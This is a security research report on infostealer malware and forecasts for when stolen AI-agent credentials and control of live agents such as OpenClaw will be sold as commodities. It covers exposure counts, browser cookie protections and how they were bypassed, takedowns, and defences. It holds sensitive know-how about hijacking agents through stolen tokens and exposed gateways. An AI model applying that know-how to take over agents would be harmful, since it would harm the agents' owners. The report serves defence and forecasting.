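A standard product needs a steady supply of similar goods. OpenClaw could provide that supply because it runs in much the same way on a very large number of computers. Several companies have counted the OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet can reach, and their counts differ by a factor of more than 20.

*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, has the earliest detailed count of exposed OpenClaw instances. Cruz gives a figure for the security company Bitsight in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. In February, the security company SecurityScorecard quickly raised its count from more than 40,000 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*) to more than 135,000 (*More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*). The last count is in CyberDesserts'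 *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Who counted | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys | Control pages with a recognizable title |
| January 27 to February 8 | More than 30,000 | Bitsight | Everything seen during the period |
| February | 40,214, later more than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Several signs that identify the program |
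| By February 25 | More than 45,000 | Cato, using the search engine Shodan | Search terms not given |
| March 24 | Almost 500,000 | Cato, using Censys | Search terms not given |
| March 31 | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, using Censys | Installations that had just answered a scan |

Some of the differences between counts reflect real change. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, so two counts taken a few days apart could both be right. Counts also depend on whether they measure installations or internet addresses. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations behind only 28,663 addresses. According to CyberDesserts, some search engines find only programs that identify themselves by name, while others recognize them by several technical signs. The two methods can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

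The last two figures, which come from the same search engine, are the hardest to reconcile. Maor ran his search live during the interview with VentureBeat and got almost 500,000, up from 230,000 the week before. A week later, CyberDesserts found about an eighth as many. Seven out of eight owners are unlikely to have taken their agents offline in a week when nothing comparable had happened to prompt them. Maor's search was probably broader and may have included old records, duplicates or pages that only mentioned the program.

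CyberDesserts believes that exposure had fallen by 53% since the peak SecurityScorecard reported, as owners reacted to warnings. A drop is plausible, but the 53% figure is only accurate if both companies counted in the same way. The counts also leave out agents that are still running but whose owners have blocked outside connections, so they don't measure how many agents are in use.

A stranger can't necessarily control an exposed agent, either. Censys found that most of the installations it could reach still required a token. Bitsight observed only that 30,000 installations were exposed, but Simonovich's article lists them as "actively compromised". Simonovich and VentureBeat both cite a better estimate of the supply, SecurityScorecard's figure of about 15,200 installations that attackers could take over through known flaws.

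The share of exposed OpenClaw deployments that are vulnerable is uncertain. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts it at 35.4%, which would fit 15,200 deployments out of about 43,000, whereas Infosecurity Magazine gives 63%. The two percentages may use different definitions of vulnerable. OpenClaw's developers have since fixed the three most serious flaws, but each owner has to install the update.

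### What stands in the way of a standard product?

Access to one agent may be worth much more than access to another running the same program, because one may control a company's accounts and the other a hobbyist's lights. A buyer can't tell which from the program's name. The same problem kept sellers from posting a price for cloud keys.

Live access also loses its value all at once. If control of an agent earns a buyer $100 a day, it is worth $3,000 if it lasts a month, but only $200 if the owner notices after two days. The buyer has to guess how long it will last, and a dishonest seller can blame the owner when the connection stops working. A seller also can't safely sell the same agent twice, as happens with logs, because the owner is more likely to notice if several people are giving it orders.

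Steering is easier to notice than copying because an agent's owner may see messages nobody in the household or company wrote, actions nobody requested, or a bill for unexplained usage. But this protects only people who pay attention. Maor says companies already have "ghost agents", which staff tried out and then forgot without removing their credentials.

Genesis Market shows that a market can overcome these obstacles. It sold access to computers that differed greatly in value by offering a standard format, exclusive access and updates. But it also had a steady flow of new victims, and customers who already knew how to make money from an online account. Nobody has yet reported a comparable group of customers for access to other people's agents.

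## Which defences lengthen the delay, and for how long?

Chrome's strongest protection for stored cookies lasted about six weeks before infostealer developers announced ways around it. Police actions have set individual malware families back by one to six months, while the trade as a whole kept growing. Tying a session to one device could work for longer, because a copied token then stops working within minutes. But each website has to adopt this protection, and it is unclear whether any AI agent has.

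### How long did Chrome's lock on cookies hold?

Until mid-2024, Chrome on Windows encrypted its cookies so that other users of the computer couldn't read them. Any program running under the victim's own account, including an infostealer, could still have Windows decrypt them. On July 30, 2024, Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024) announced a stronger protection called App-Bound Encryption. A Windows service with higher privileges now checks which program made the request and decrypts the cookies only for Chrome.

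In late September, BleepingComputer reported that the developers of six infostealers (Meduza, WhiteSnake, Lumma, Lumar, Vidar and StealC) claimed to have overcome the lock. Meduza and WhiteSnake had done so more than two weeks earlier, by about September 10. CyberInsider instead calls Lumma the first and dates its update to September 12, 44 days after Google's announcement, with a release to all customers on September 18. By either account, the lock held for about six weeks. Vidar and StealC needed about eight weeks to overcome it.

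Researchers confirmed that Lumma and Vidar could take cookies from the latest version of Chrome. The evidence that the other malware could do so was weaker, and developers also use such claims as advertising. The developers of Rhadamanthys, for example, boasted that they had bypassed Chrome's protection in ten minutes.

Four of the six developers had also announced in 2023 that they could revive expired Google sessions. In both cases they already knew that customers wanted cookies. Their speed also fits the model of Allodi and colleagues, in which attackers keep an old method until it stops making money. Chrome's update made the old method fail on one computer after another, so these developers had no reason to wait.

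Google (2024) expected the lock to make theft more expensive and easier for security software to notice, but never promised that it would be unbreakable. A spokesperson told BleepingComputer in September that thieves had switched to more visible techniques. Thieves remained easier to detect even after they had broken the lock. SpyCloud, a company that collects stolen logs, reports in *Peers Held, StealC Didn’t* that an infostealer called VoidStealer appeared in December 2025, about 16 months after Google introduced the lock, with a way around it that was much harder to notice.

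### Why does a copied token fail on another device?

Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, concede that software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies on any operating system. Device-bound session credentials (DBSC), the browser feature they describe, therefore let the thief have the cookie and make the copy useless. It works in five steps:

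1. The user logs in, and the website asks the browser to create a pair of keys for the session.
2. The private key stays in a security chip on the device, which never releases it. The website keeps the matching public key.
3. The website issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
4. When the cookie runs out, the website sends the browser a challenge. The chip signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature and issues a new cookie.
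5. A thief who has copied the cookie to another computer can't sign the next challenge, so the website refuses to renew it.

The copy does work until it expires. If thieves steal tokens at random points in their lifetime L, and nobody cancels them, the share that still work after a time t is

share still working = 1 − t/L

and zero once t is longer than L. Suppose a log takes one day to reach a buyer. Of the tokens that last 90 days, 99% would still work, but none of those that last 12 hours would. A five-minute cookie would give the thief two and a half minutes on average. Delitz (2025), in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, gives five to ten minutes as a typical lifetime. That is too short for resale through a shop, though a thief with automated software could still do damage in that time.

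DBSC requires changes to the website as well as the browser, because the website has to store the public key, send the challenges and refuse to renew copied cookies. Rubery explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* that a website needs two new server addresses, one to register a session and one to renew it. According to Helme, who built a site for testing the feature, a browser that doesn't support DBSC ignores the website's request and keeps using ordinary cookies. A website can therefore switch DBSC on without locking anyone out, but visitors whose browsers don't support it won't get its protection.

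A website can also implement DBSC incorrectly without noticing. When Helme and his colleagues added it to the web service Report URI, two faults turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to work.

### How far has DBSC spread?

Google announced device bound sessions in April 2024, in *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*. A beta version followed on July 29, 2025, according to IT Brew (2025).

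Sources disagree on whether Chrome 145 or Chrome 146 brought DBSC to the public because the rollout started with version 145 and the official launch came with version 146. Google (2026) listed DBSC among the features of Chrome 145 on February 10, and Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a gradual rollout from that version on Windows and from Chrome 147 on Macs. Ackerman and colleagues then announced "public availability" on Windows with Chrome 146 on April 9. Google took 22 months to get from announcing DBSC to first releasing it, about 15 times as long as Lumma took to overcome App-Bound Encryption.

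On May 28, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) reported that DBSC was on by default for Google's business customers and available to personal account holders. Delitz, who checked other browsers in October 2026, found that Microsoft's Edge had added DBSC, while Mozilla opposed it for Firefox and Apple had announced nothing for Safari. Helme, however, still counts Chrome as the only browser with it. Okta took part in Google's trials and has since launched its own device-bound sign-on for Windows and Macs. It is unclear how many other websites have adopted DBSC, and after examining its August 2026 logs, Okta wrote that it was still "early days".

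Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in theft of the sessions that DBSC protects, but give no figure. Okta's logs contained thousands of Google tokens with future expiry dates, but they can't confirm the reduction because Okta checked only the dates and didn't test whether Google would accept the tokens from another computer.

There has apparently been no confirmed case of an infostealer defeating DBSC in ten months. This is only weak evidence that DBSC is strong, because thieves can still find plenty of sessions it doesn't protect and have little reason to attack it. Chrome can provide DBSC only on devices with a security chip, and doesn't yet offer it on phones or Linux computers. When people use one login to enter many websites, DBSC doesn't yet tie all the resulting sessions to the same device, though Google is working on this.

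The most important gap in DBSC is malware that stays on the computer and uses the session there. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), the record of the decision to release DBSC, treats forcing malware to act locally as part of the plan, since such malware is easier to detect. But criminals have experience with malware that stays in place, such as the malware behind Genesis Market, which remained on some victims' computers for months. DBSC might therefore push part of the trade from selling copied sessions back to selling access to infected machines, which is harder to sell to many buyers at once.

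### Do police actions shrink the trade?

Police mostly seize servers and web addresses, and criminals can replace both. The table shows how long the malware or the trade took to recover.

| Action | What police took or disrupted | Effect on volume | Recovery or replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Market, April 2023 | The shop's web addresses | Unclear | The rival shop Russian Market carried on |
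| RedLine and META, October 2024 | Servers and a customer database | Unclear | RedLine still active 20 months later |
| Lumma, May 2025 | About 2,300 web addresses | A slight dip | Usual level within about two months |
| DanaBot, May 2025 | Its infrastructure | Six months of silence | New version after six months |
| Rhadamanthys, November 2025 | Some of more than 1,025 servers | Unclear | Active seven months later |
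| StealC, June 2026 | Some of 296 servers | Down 58% | Rebuilt within 20 weeks |

The Genesis seizure closed a shop but left the infostealers that had supplied it running. The next large action targeted the malware. EuropaWire (2024) reports that investigators found more than 1,200 servers running RedLine and a second infostealer, META, and shut down the operation on October 28, 2024. They also obtained a customer list. RedLine lost its place among the leading families, but SpyCloud was still recording new RedLine infections in mid-2026. SpyCloud's comparison sets each family's earlier level to 100, so it shows how much infections have changed but not how many there are.

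Lumma recovered much faster. Albanian Daily News' *Europol and Microsoft Disrupt World's Largest Infostealer Lumma* (2025) gives Microsoft's count of over 394,000 infected computers in the two months before the disruption, or about 6,400 a day. According to Trend Micro's *Back to Business*, Lumma's developer wrote on a criminal forum that the main server was in a country where police couldn't seize it. The developer claimed that police had instead broken in remotely and wiped its disks and backups twice. Trend Micro saw attacks on its own customers dip only slightly in May and return to usual levels in June and July.

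Lumma declined further that autumn, after somebody published the identities of its alleged core members. Trend Micro describes a "significant upheaval" in the market, and according to SpyCloud's count, Vidar had overtaken Lumma by November. Vidar had also released a rewritten version in October, so the exposure may explain only part of the change. In its *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Recorded Future describes Lumma as resilient and thinks Vidar and others only partly filled the gap.

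The actions against DanaBot, Rhadamanthys and StealC were part of Operation Endgame, a series of international police operations against rented malware. The action against DanaBot seems to have caused the longest delay, since Daily Security Review's *DanaBot Resurfaces with New Windows Variant Six Months After Takedown* found no new version for half a year. In November 2025, police targeted Rhadamanthys and two other programs, and National Technology News' *Europol leads global strike on cybercrime networks* reports one arrest, in Athens.

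StealC is the best-measured case. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that in June 2026 police disabled 326 servers and 142 web addresses belonging to StealC, Amadey and a third program. Proofpoint, which helped with the operation, attributes 296 of the servers to StealC and Amadey. SpyCloud's average daily count of new StealC victims fell from 389 before the action to 162 after it.

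StealC averaged nearly 9,500 victims a day at its January peak, but its volume had fallen by about 96% before the police acted. SpyCloud estimates that the action had prevented about 900 infections by July 5. If infections had stayed at 389 a day, the estimate would have been about 2,500, so SpyCloud presumably assumed that StealC would have kept shrinking without the action. The daily figures just after the action may also be too low, because some logs take time to reach collectors.

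SpyCloud has two explanations for the earlier collapse. Rivals such as Vidar offered newer malware that was harder to detect, and in January 2026 researchers publicized a flaw in StealC's control panel that exposed information about its customers. The steepest fall came at about the same time. If the publicity caused that fall, embarrassing StealC's developers did far more damage than seizing their servers. The only evidence for this is the timing, but publishing such flaws takes few resources and doesn't require the cooperation of the country where the servers are.

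StealC's developers rebuilt their network, and on November 12, 2026, police announced a second action that took down 102 StealC servers. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, reports that investigators traced the new network to a hosting company that the FBI had seized in October. Police made no arrests, but they found 6.4 million credentials stolen by StealC and two other programs. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, attributes these to 6.4 million victims, but Martin's figure of just over 40,000 victims, or about 160 credentials each, is more plausible.

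The other families in SpyCloud's comparison, including Vidar and Lumma, held steady or grew when StealC fell in June. This is good evidence that the police caused StealC's final drop, since a general slump would have affected all the families. Buyers of logs therefore lost very little supply. Flashpoint's count of infected devices rose by more than a quarter between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, despite the actions against Lumma and Rhadamanthys, though the trade might have grown faster without those actions.

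A takedown could delay the trade in a new credential if only one infostealer collected it. It is too late for this to work with the credentials of AI coding tools, because at least eleven infostealers already have rules for collecting them.

### Which of these protections do agents have?

Most protections available to agents work like one of the browser defences. Public evidence on which products use them is patchy, and it covers the protections some products offer better than the ones their users switch on.

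| Protection | Evidence of use by late 2026 | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| System keychain instead of a plain file | Some AI coding tools use protected storage for some connections; OpenClaw can run on a key in a plain file | Malware written to read that storage |
| Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions | Some agent connections use short-lived tokens | Theft of the longer-lived token that renews them |
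| Token bound to one client | Google accounts in Chrome; unclear for agents | Theft of the binding key, if malware can copy it |
| Spending limit | OpenAI and Anthropic offer limits on API keys | Theft of data, and spending up to the limit |
| Restriction by network address | Some API keys allow it | Requests from the infected computer |
| Automatic logout | Anthropic ended stolen Claude sessions in August 2026 | Theft of the next session while the malware remains |

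A keychain is a store for secrets that the operating system protects. Moving an agent's keys there should defeat a general file sweep, which would copy only encrypted data. It would do less against malware with a rule written for the agent. Under the standard protection on Windows, any program running under the user's account can have the data decrypted, a weakness that Google tried to fix in Chrome. Once developers of infostealers want a credential badly enough, a keychain may delay them no longer than Chrome's fix did, which was six weeks. It should help more with a new or obscure agent, because thieves would first need to write a rule for it, which took them up to 16 months for Claude Code.

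Short-lived tokens help only if the thief can't renew them. Okta found that most tokens of one common type in its logs lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but malware can also steal the refresh token used to renew them. Okta therefore recommends keeping the refresh token in a keychain or password manager. If a thief still gets the token, narrow permissions limit the damage. The Vercel intruder got so far partly because an employee had given an AI product full access to a work account.

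Okta also recommends proof of possession, which does for programs what DBSC does for browsers. The program has to sign its requests with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. The key therefore has to be stored where malware can't copy it. The infostealer that copied a victim's OpenClaw files in February 2026 also took the device's private key, which it could not have done if the key had been in a chip that never releases it.

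Spending limits instead reduce the value of a stolen key. With a limit of $100, a thief who resells the usage at 70% to 90% off would make at most $10 to $30, which may not be worth the effort of finding a customer. But a limit doesn't protect files or email, and owners of busy agents have to set it high enough to cover the agents' work.

A service can restrict a key to certain network addresses and refuse a copy used from anywhere else. This suits an agent on a company server better than one on a laptop that often changes networks. After a theft, a service can also log a session out automatically once it detects that the session has moved to a new device or address. Criminals try to avoid detection with tools that imitate the victim's browser and location, so the logout may come late or not at all.

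None of these measures stops an intruder who gives the agent orders from the infected computer, because the agent reads its own keychain, renews its own tokens and signs with its own key, and its requests come from the usual address. Narrow permissions and spending limits still apply, because they restrict the agent itself. A rule that the owner must approve risky actions also applies, as long as the intruder can't give the approval.

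## How fast will agent credentials and control channels become commodities?

There is about an even chance that by September 2027 most leading infostealers will collect agent credentials by default, and about the same chance that criminals will sell those credentials as a separate product by the end of that year. Posted prices for control of live agents will probably not appear until 2030 or later, if at all. These are this report's own estimates, made on December 6, 2026, and are based on a few close comparisons because the average of all past delays is a very poor guide.

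### When did each credential reach each milestone?

Where the true date is unknown, the table gives the latest possible date. "Not by 6 December 2026" means that no public report had confirmed the milestone by then, though it may already have been reached.

| Credential | Release | First theft | Dedicated collection | Standard collection | Separate sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | 1994 | By March 2018 | By 2019 | By October 2021 | March 2018 |
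| Session tokens | Mid-1990s | By late 2019 | By 2019, with cookies | By October 2021 | By June 2021 |
| Desktop wallets | January 2009 | By June 2011 | By June 2011 | By October 2021 | Not by 6 December 2026 |
| Extension wallets | July 2016 | By June 2021 | By June 2021 | By February 2023 | Not by 6 December 2026 |
| Cloud keys | March 2006 | By August 2020 | By August 2020 | Probably by September 2026 | Not by 6 December 2026 |
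| AI accounts | November 2022 | By June 2023 | Not needed | At release | March 2023 |
| Coding-agent credentials | February 2025 (Claude Code) | By August 2026 | By May 2026 | Not by 6 December 2026 | Not by 6 December 2026 |
| OpenClaw credentials | November 2025 | By February 2026 | Not by 6 December 2026 | Not by 6 December 2026 | Not by 6 December 2026 |

Dedicated collection from coding agents was under way a month before the date that Kynx gives. *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (Vincent and Rousseau, 2026) reported on May 27 that a version of Amatera was collecting API keys from the coding assistants Cline and Continue. The paper calls Amatera the first infostealer built to steal such keys, though Amatera also targeted more than 175 wallet extensions. The campaign had been running since March, so the rule for collecting these keys may be a couple of months older than the report.

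### How long did each step take?

The next table converts the dates into delays in months. For extension wallets, July 2016 to June 2021 is 59 months and June 2021 to February 2023 is another 20, for a total of 79. If only the year of a release is known, the count starts in July of that year, and "by 2019" counts as December 2019.

| Credential | Release to dedicated collection | Dedicated to standard collection | Release to standard collection | Release to separate sale |
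|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | 305 | Unknown | 327 | 284 |
| Session tokens | Same rule as cookies | Unknown | Same rule as cookies | 311 |
| Desktop wallets | 29 | 124 | 153 | At least 215 |
| Extension wallets | 59 | 20 | 79 | At least 125 |
| Cloud keys | 173 | 73 | 246 | At least 249 |
| AI accounts | – | – | 0 | 4 |
| **Range of the above** | 29 to 305 | 20 to 124 | 0 to 327 | 4 to at least 311 |
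| **Median of the above** | 116 | 73 | 153 | At least 232 |
| Coding-agent credentials | 15 | At least 7 | At least 22 | At least 22 |
| OpenClaw credentials | At least 13 | – | At least 13 | At least 13 |

The range and median leave out the agents because those are what we want to predict. We can give only a minimum for the median delay before separate sale, since three of the six older credentials have no confirmed sale. In order, the six delays are 4, at least 125, at least 215, at least 249, 284 and 311 months. The median is the average of the middle two, which is at least 232 months, or more than 19 years.

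Infostealers had a rule targeting coding agents 15 months after Claude Code came out. That is about half the shortest delay for any older kind of credential, but the older delays vary so much that an even shorter one isn't very surprising.

### How well do past delays predict a new one?

One way to test a forecasting method is to treat a past case as unknown and predict it from the others. In this table, the prediction for each credential is the median delay of the other older credentials. A plus sign means the prediction was too late, and a minus sign means it was too early.

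| Credential left out | Dedicated collection: predicted | Actual | Error | Standard collection: predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | 59 | 305 | −246 | 116 | 327 | −211 |
| Desktop wallets | 173 | 29 | +144 | 163 | 153 | +10 |
| Extension wallets | 173 | 59 | +114 | 200 | 79 | +121 |
| Cloud keys | 59 | 173 | −114 | 116 | 246 | −130 |
| AI accounts | – | – | – | 200 | 0 | +200 |
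| Coding-agent credentials | 116 | 15 | +101 | 153 | Not reached | – |

The method's typical error is 114 months for dedicated collection and 130 months for standard collection, or about ten years. Its one good prediction, for desktop wallets, is probably luck. The method would predict standard collection for coding agents in November 2037, which is hard to believe when at least eleven infostealers already have rules for these agents.

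Measuring from dedicated collection works a little better. It predicts cloud keys to within a month but misses both kinds of wallet by about six and a half years. For separate sale, the method uses the other five credentials to predict a delay of at least 249 months for AI accounts, but ChatGPT accounts were on sale after four months.

### Does it help to count from wide use?

Thieves have little reason to target software that almost nobody uses, so the measurement could start when a technology becomes popular. Nobody has recorded that month for each credential, so the table uses a different marker for each one.

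| Credential | Marker for wide use | Dedicated collection: from release | From wide use | Standard collection: from release | From wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | About 2000 (assumed) | 305 | 233 | 327 | 255 |
| Desktop wallets | February 2011, when a bitcoin reached a dollar | 29 | 4 | 153 | 128 |
| Extension wallets | July 2020, when MetaMask had half a million monthly users | 59 | 11 | 79 | 31 |
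| Cloud keys | December 2013, when thieves were using leaked keys | 173 | 80 | 246 | 153 |
| AI accounts | November 2022 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Coding-agent credentials | Early 2025 | 15 | 15 | At least 22 | At least 22 |

SOCRadar describes aggressive adoption of AI tools by developers in the first months of 2025, which is also when Claude Code came out. Adoption and release therefore give about the same starting date for coding agents, but they differ more for OpenClaw. Intel 471 dates OpenClaw's surge in popularity to late January 2026, and an infostealer had taken one user's credentials within about three weeks of that surge, or three months of release.

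When we count from the point a credential came into wide use, the median time to dedicated collection for the older credentials falls from 116 months to about 46, and the typical error in the same test falls from 114 months to 69. For standard collection, the median falls only from 153 months to 128, and the error from 130 to 110. Popularity seems to explain when the first developer writes a rule much better than it explains when most of the others follow.

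Even this improvement is partly illusory, because anyone who picks the markers today already knows when the thefts happened, and two of the markers measure money more than use. If the marker were ten million MetaMask users, for example, wide use would come two months after RedLine's list.

### This report's estimates

The arithmetic alone is not enough for a forecast, so the estimates below rely on the older credentials that most resemble agent credentials. Each estimate gives the month when public evidence would confirm the milestone, because all the older dates were set that way.

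| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most leading infostealer families collect agent credentials by default | February 2027 | September 2027 | December 2029 |
| Criminals sell agent credentials as a separate product | January 2027 | December 2027 | December 2030 |
| Criminals sell control of live agents at posted prices | December 2027 | December 2030 | No date |

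### When will the leading families follow?

If the gap between dedicated and standard collection is the same as for extension wallets (20 months), collection of agent credentials would become standard in January 2028. The date would be June 2032 with the gap for cloud keys and September 2036 with the gap for desktop wallets.

Extension wallets are the closest match to agent credentials. They were new files from software that was quickly becoming popular, and infostealers could already collect similar files. Cloud keys took longer, probably because few victims had one, and agent credentials could be delayed for the same reason. In the logs Okta examined, only 26 of 5,871 computers had a session token for Cursor, although 404 had one for Anthropic.

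The estimate is a few months earlier than January 2028 because one leading family may already have rules for collecting agent credentials. Remus, whose first campaigns Krejsa and Rubín date to February 2026, had such rules by September. If Remus counts as part of Lumma, only one of the other two leading families, Vidar and StealC, has to add such rules before most of the three are collecting agent credentials; otherwise, two of the three still have to.

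Suppose that there is a 75% chance that Remus counts as Lumma, and that each leading family without rules adds them by a given date with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of standard collection = 0.75 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.25 × [3p² − 2p³]

For this to reach 50% by September 2027, p, each family's chance of adding a publicly reported rule in the next nine months, needs to be only about 35%. That figure is a judgment, but it seems reasonable because the rules take so little work to add and because researchers named at least eleven infostealers with them between May and October. However, Flashpoint monitors more than thirty active families, so most may still lack them. The families also watch one another, which makes it more likely that all of them add rules or none do.

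Vidar is the most important infostealer to watch because it rose to the top of the market after the police actions of 2025, as Intrinsec's *Chaos is a ladder* (2026) describes. If Vidar added a rule for collecting agent credentials, they would probably become a commodity soon afterwards, unless the police disrupted Vidar as well. SOCRadar's figures suggest that such a disruption would delay this by only a few months. The number of stolen accounts for AI and developer platforms fell by 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025, after the action against Lumma, but was back to 90% of its earlier level by the fourth quarter.

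The February 2027 date assumes that the remaining developers will act as fast as they did in 2023, when six rivals took no more than ten weeks to copy a way of reviving Google sessions. They may be less sure of the demand this time, which could slow them down.

### When will agent credentials have their own market?

An agent's two kinds of secret will probably sell in different ways. Model keys and login tokens resemble ChatGPT accounts, which had buyers within four months. Tokens for connected services resemble cloud keys, whose value varies so much that sellers auction them or keep them for their own use. The estimate mainly covers model keys and login tokens.

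Most of what a market for agent credentials needs already exists. Okta found both a vendor specializing in session tokens for AI services and software that picks those tokens out of logs. According to Markovic, the shop with AI-written profiles lets customers search by a victim's job, employer and access. UT Austin's *The new infostealer sorts its victims for you* (2026) describes a kit advertised as automatically ranking infected computers, which gives high value to the credentials on developers' and researchers' laptops. A seller could adapt any of these to sell agent credentials by adding a category.

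Other criminals search stolen data on request. SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential searches from infostealer data* (2026) summarizes the security company Flare's study of 470 forum posts. Customers name a company, platform, country or type of account, and the seller extracts the matching logins. But the usual product is a list of passwords, not the tokens or keys an agent stores, and customers often complain of invalid or duplicate entries. Complaints about invalid entries would probably get worse if sellers offered tokens, because tokens expire much sooner than passwords.

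Resellers of AI access have mostly kept stolen keys and sold only the use of a model, but automated hacking tools may create new demand for the keys themselves. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such tool, advertised on a restricted forum, that runs on stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The seller supplies no model, so customers need their own keys. Bitsight, the security company that found the advertisement, expects criminals to start selling stolen keys just to power such tools. The seller's claim that the tool found 1,072 security flaws on 199 computers is unverified.

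Cheap models limit what those customers will pay. According to Pogorelec, one reseller charges $0.053 per million words or word fragments sent to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The official price is $1.12, about 21 times as much. Skilled criminals are also moving to open-weight models on rented servers, where no provider can ban them. If those models are good enough for most crime, stolen keys will appeal mainly to customers who need the best model or want someone else to take the blame.

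There is a substantial chance that no such market will ever appear, because wallets and cloud keys still have none after ten years or more. But one seems more likely than not, because model keys have an obvious mass use, which wallets and cloud keys either lacked or didn't need.

### When will control of an agent have a posted price?

Control of a live agent is more like access to a computer or a company's network than like a log, because the buyer needs something that is still running. Genesis Market posted prices for infected computers, usually between $1 and $20, while access to companies tends to sell by negotiation or auction. The only known offer that included an OpenClaw agent had a negotiable price of $25,000.

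If a market for agents develops, it will probably split in the same way. Sellers could list agents on home computers at a low fixed price, while those who control a company's agent would look for the highest bidder. The estimate concerns the first group, which would count as a commodity once a shop offers any customer several live agents at fixed prices and sells control of the agent as the product, not just as a bonus with the computer.

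The delays in the combined table are a poor guide to when agent credentials and control channels will become commodities, because shops selling access to computers existed years before agents did. ChatGPT accounts went on sale quickly because there were already shops to sell them. The estimate of a 10% chance by December 2027 allows for the possibility that an existing shop adds agents to its stock.

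Supply is a bigger obstacle. Genesis sold between 20,000 and 28,000 bots in 161 days in 2021, or 124 to 174 a day. In early 2026, SecurityScorecard estimated that attackers could take over about 15,200 OpenClaw installations. A shop selling them at Genesis's rate would run out in three to four months, and it would lose others as owners installed updates. It would need a constant flow of newly infected computers running agents.

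Ordinary logs might provide that flow. Hudson Rock notes that the gateway token in the log from February 2026 would have let a stranger connect to the victim's OpenClaw agent if the gateway was reachable from outside. Someone who pays $10 for a log may therefore already be buying control of an agent without knowing it. To sell that control as a product, a shop would have to keep checking that each agent was reachable and refund customers when one disappeared. Genesis did something similar for its bots, but nobody has yet reported enough demand for agents to cover the cost of this work.

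### What could make these dates wrong?

The weakest point is the number of cases. Half a dozen would be few even if they were independent, and these aren't. One rule collects both cookies and session tokens, and the code for desktop wallets helped developers collect extension wallets. If nothing distinguishes a new credential from n older ones, its delay is equally likely to take any place in the order, and the chance that it falls between the shortest and the longest is

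(n − 1) / (n + 1)

On this evidence alone, a forecast that the next delay to standard collection will fall within the range of the five older ones, zero to 27 years, has at most a 67% chance of being right. The chance falls to 50% if the cases are so closely related that they count as only three independent ones. For dedicated collection, the chance was 60%, and coding agents fell outside the range.

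Denser reporting today makes agents appear faster than older targets, whose delays measured from release are mostly maximums. It affects the estimate for standard collection less, because that estimate starts from dedicated collection of agent credentials, which researchers recorded recently. Correcting the older dates wouldn't necessarily change the median gap, either. Desktop wallets were probably a standard target by 2020, and moving that date to January 2020 cuts their gap from 124 months to 103 but leaves the median at 73. With today's better records, the next milestone should also become public within weeks of being reached, provided that researchers keep checking for it.

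Writing malware with AI could shorten the delays, but AI may do more to speed up separate sale, because it can do the tedious work of sorting logs. Kynx's developer had help from Gemini, and ThaiCERT's *Arkanix Stealer Malware Found Leveraging LLMs to Develop Code and Upgrade Features* (2026) describes another infostealer that Kaspersky thinks a developer wrote with AI, saving much time and money. But adding a rule for one more folder never took much of either. AI probably helps newcomers most, and newcomers don't count towards standard collection until they become popular. Arkanix's developer, for instance, closed the project's control panel and chat server two months after launch.

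If agents kept their keys in security chips, copied tokens would be worth much less, and a separate market for them might never develop. Thieves would then have more reason to sell control of the agent where it runs, so better storage would move the two estimates in opposite directions. Weaker protection might not delay thieves for long, since they bypassed Chrome's cookie protection in about six weeks.

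Of the objections, general file sweeps are the most likely to make a forecast date wrong. If the leading malware families' sweeps already take agents' files by default, collection is already standard but unproven. The OpenClaw theft of February 2026 can't settle this, because one log doesn't establish a default. If a sweep works well, malware developers may also never need to add a dedicated rule for OpenClaw. Published lists of the default settings in Vidar and StealC would be better evidence of what the sweeps take than any number of stolen logs.

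### What have others predicted?

Published forecasts mostly agree that infostealers will target agents more, but none gives a date or a probability. All but one come from companies that sell protection.

Hudson Rock has made the boldest predictions. In January 2026 it warned about OpenClaw, three weeks before the first reported theft. It then predicted that developers would "rapidly" release modules for agents like OpenClaw. That was right about agents in general, as Vincent and Rousseau's report on Amatera showed 100 days later, but no confirmed module for OpenClaw itself had appeared after almost ten months.

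In a later list of trends, Hudson Rock reported "a surge in infections specifically designed to retrieve OpenClaw configuration files" and predicted more as businesses adopt agents. If true, criminals were already using malware dedicated to collecting OpenClaw files. But the list names no malware, gives no numbers, and links only to the February case, which Hudson Rock had attributed to a broad sweep.

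Intel 471's similar prediction about OpenClaw, from March, also remains unconfirmed. Rubín expects a leading family to add a given agent "once criminals see enough users, valuable accounts, or resale demand". His forecast fits the history of wallets and cloud keys well, but it would be hard to disprove because any delay could mean that demand was still too low.

Drawing on their company's "three laws" of criminal adoption, Boyton and Sancho say that criminals change methods quickly when their established one weakens and a clearly more efficient one appears. They think both conditions now hold for automated crime. Only the first clearly holds for agent credentials. Passwords are losing value, but browser session tokens still work well, and few criminals have yet shown that they earn more from an agent's files.

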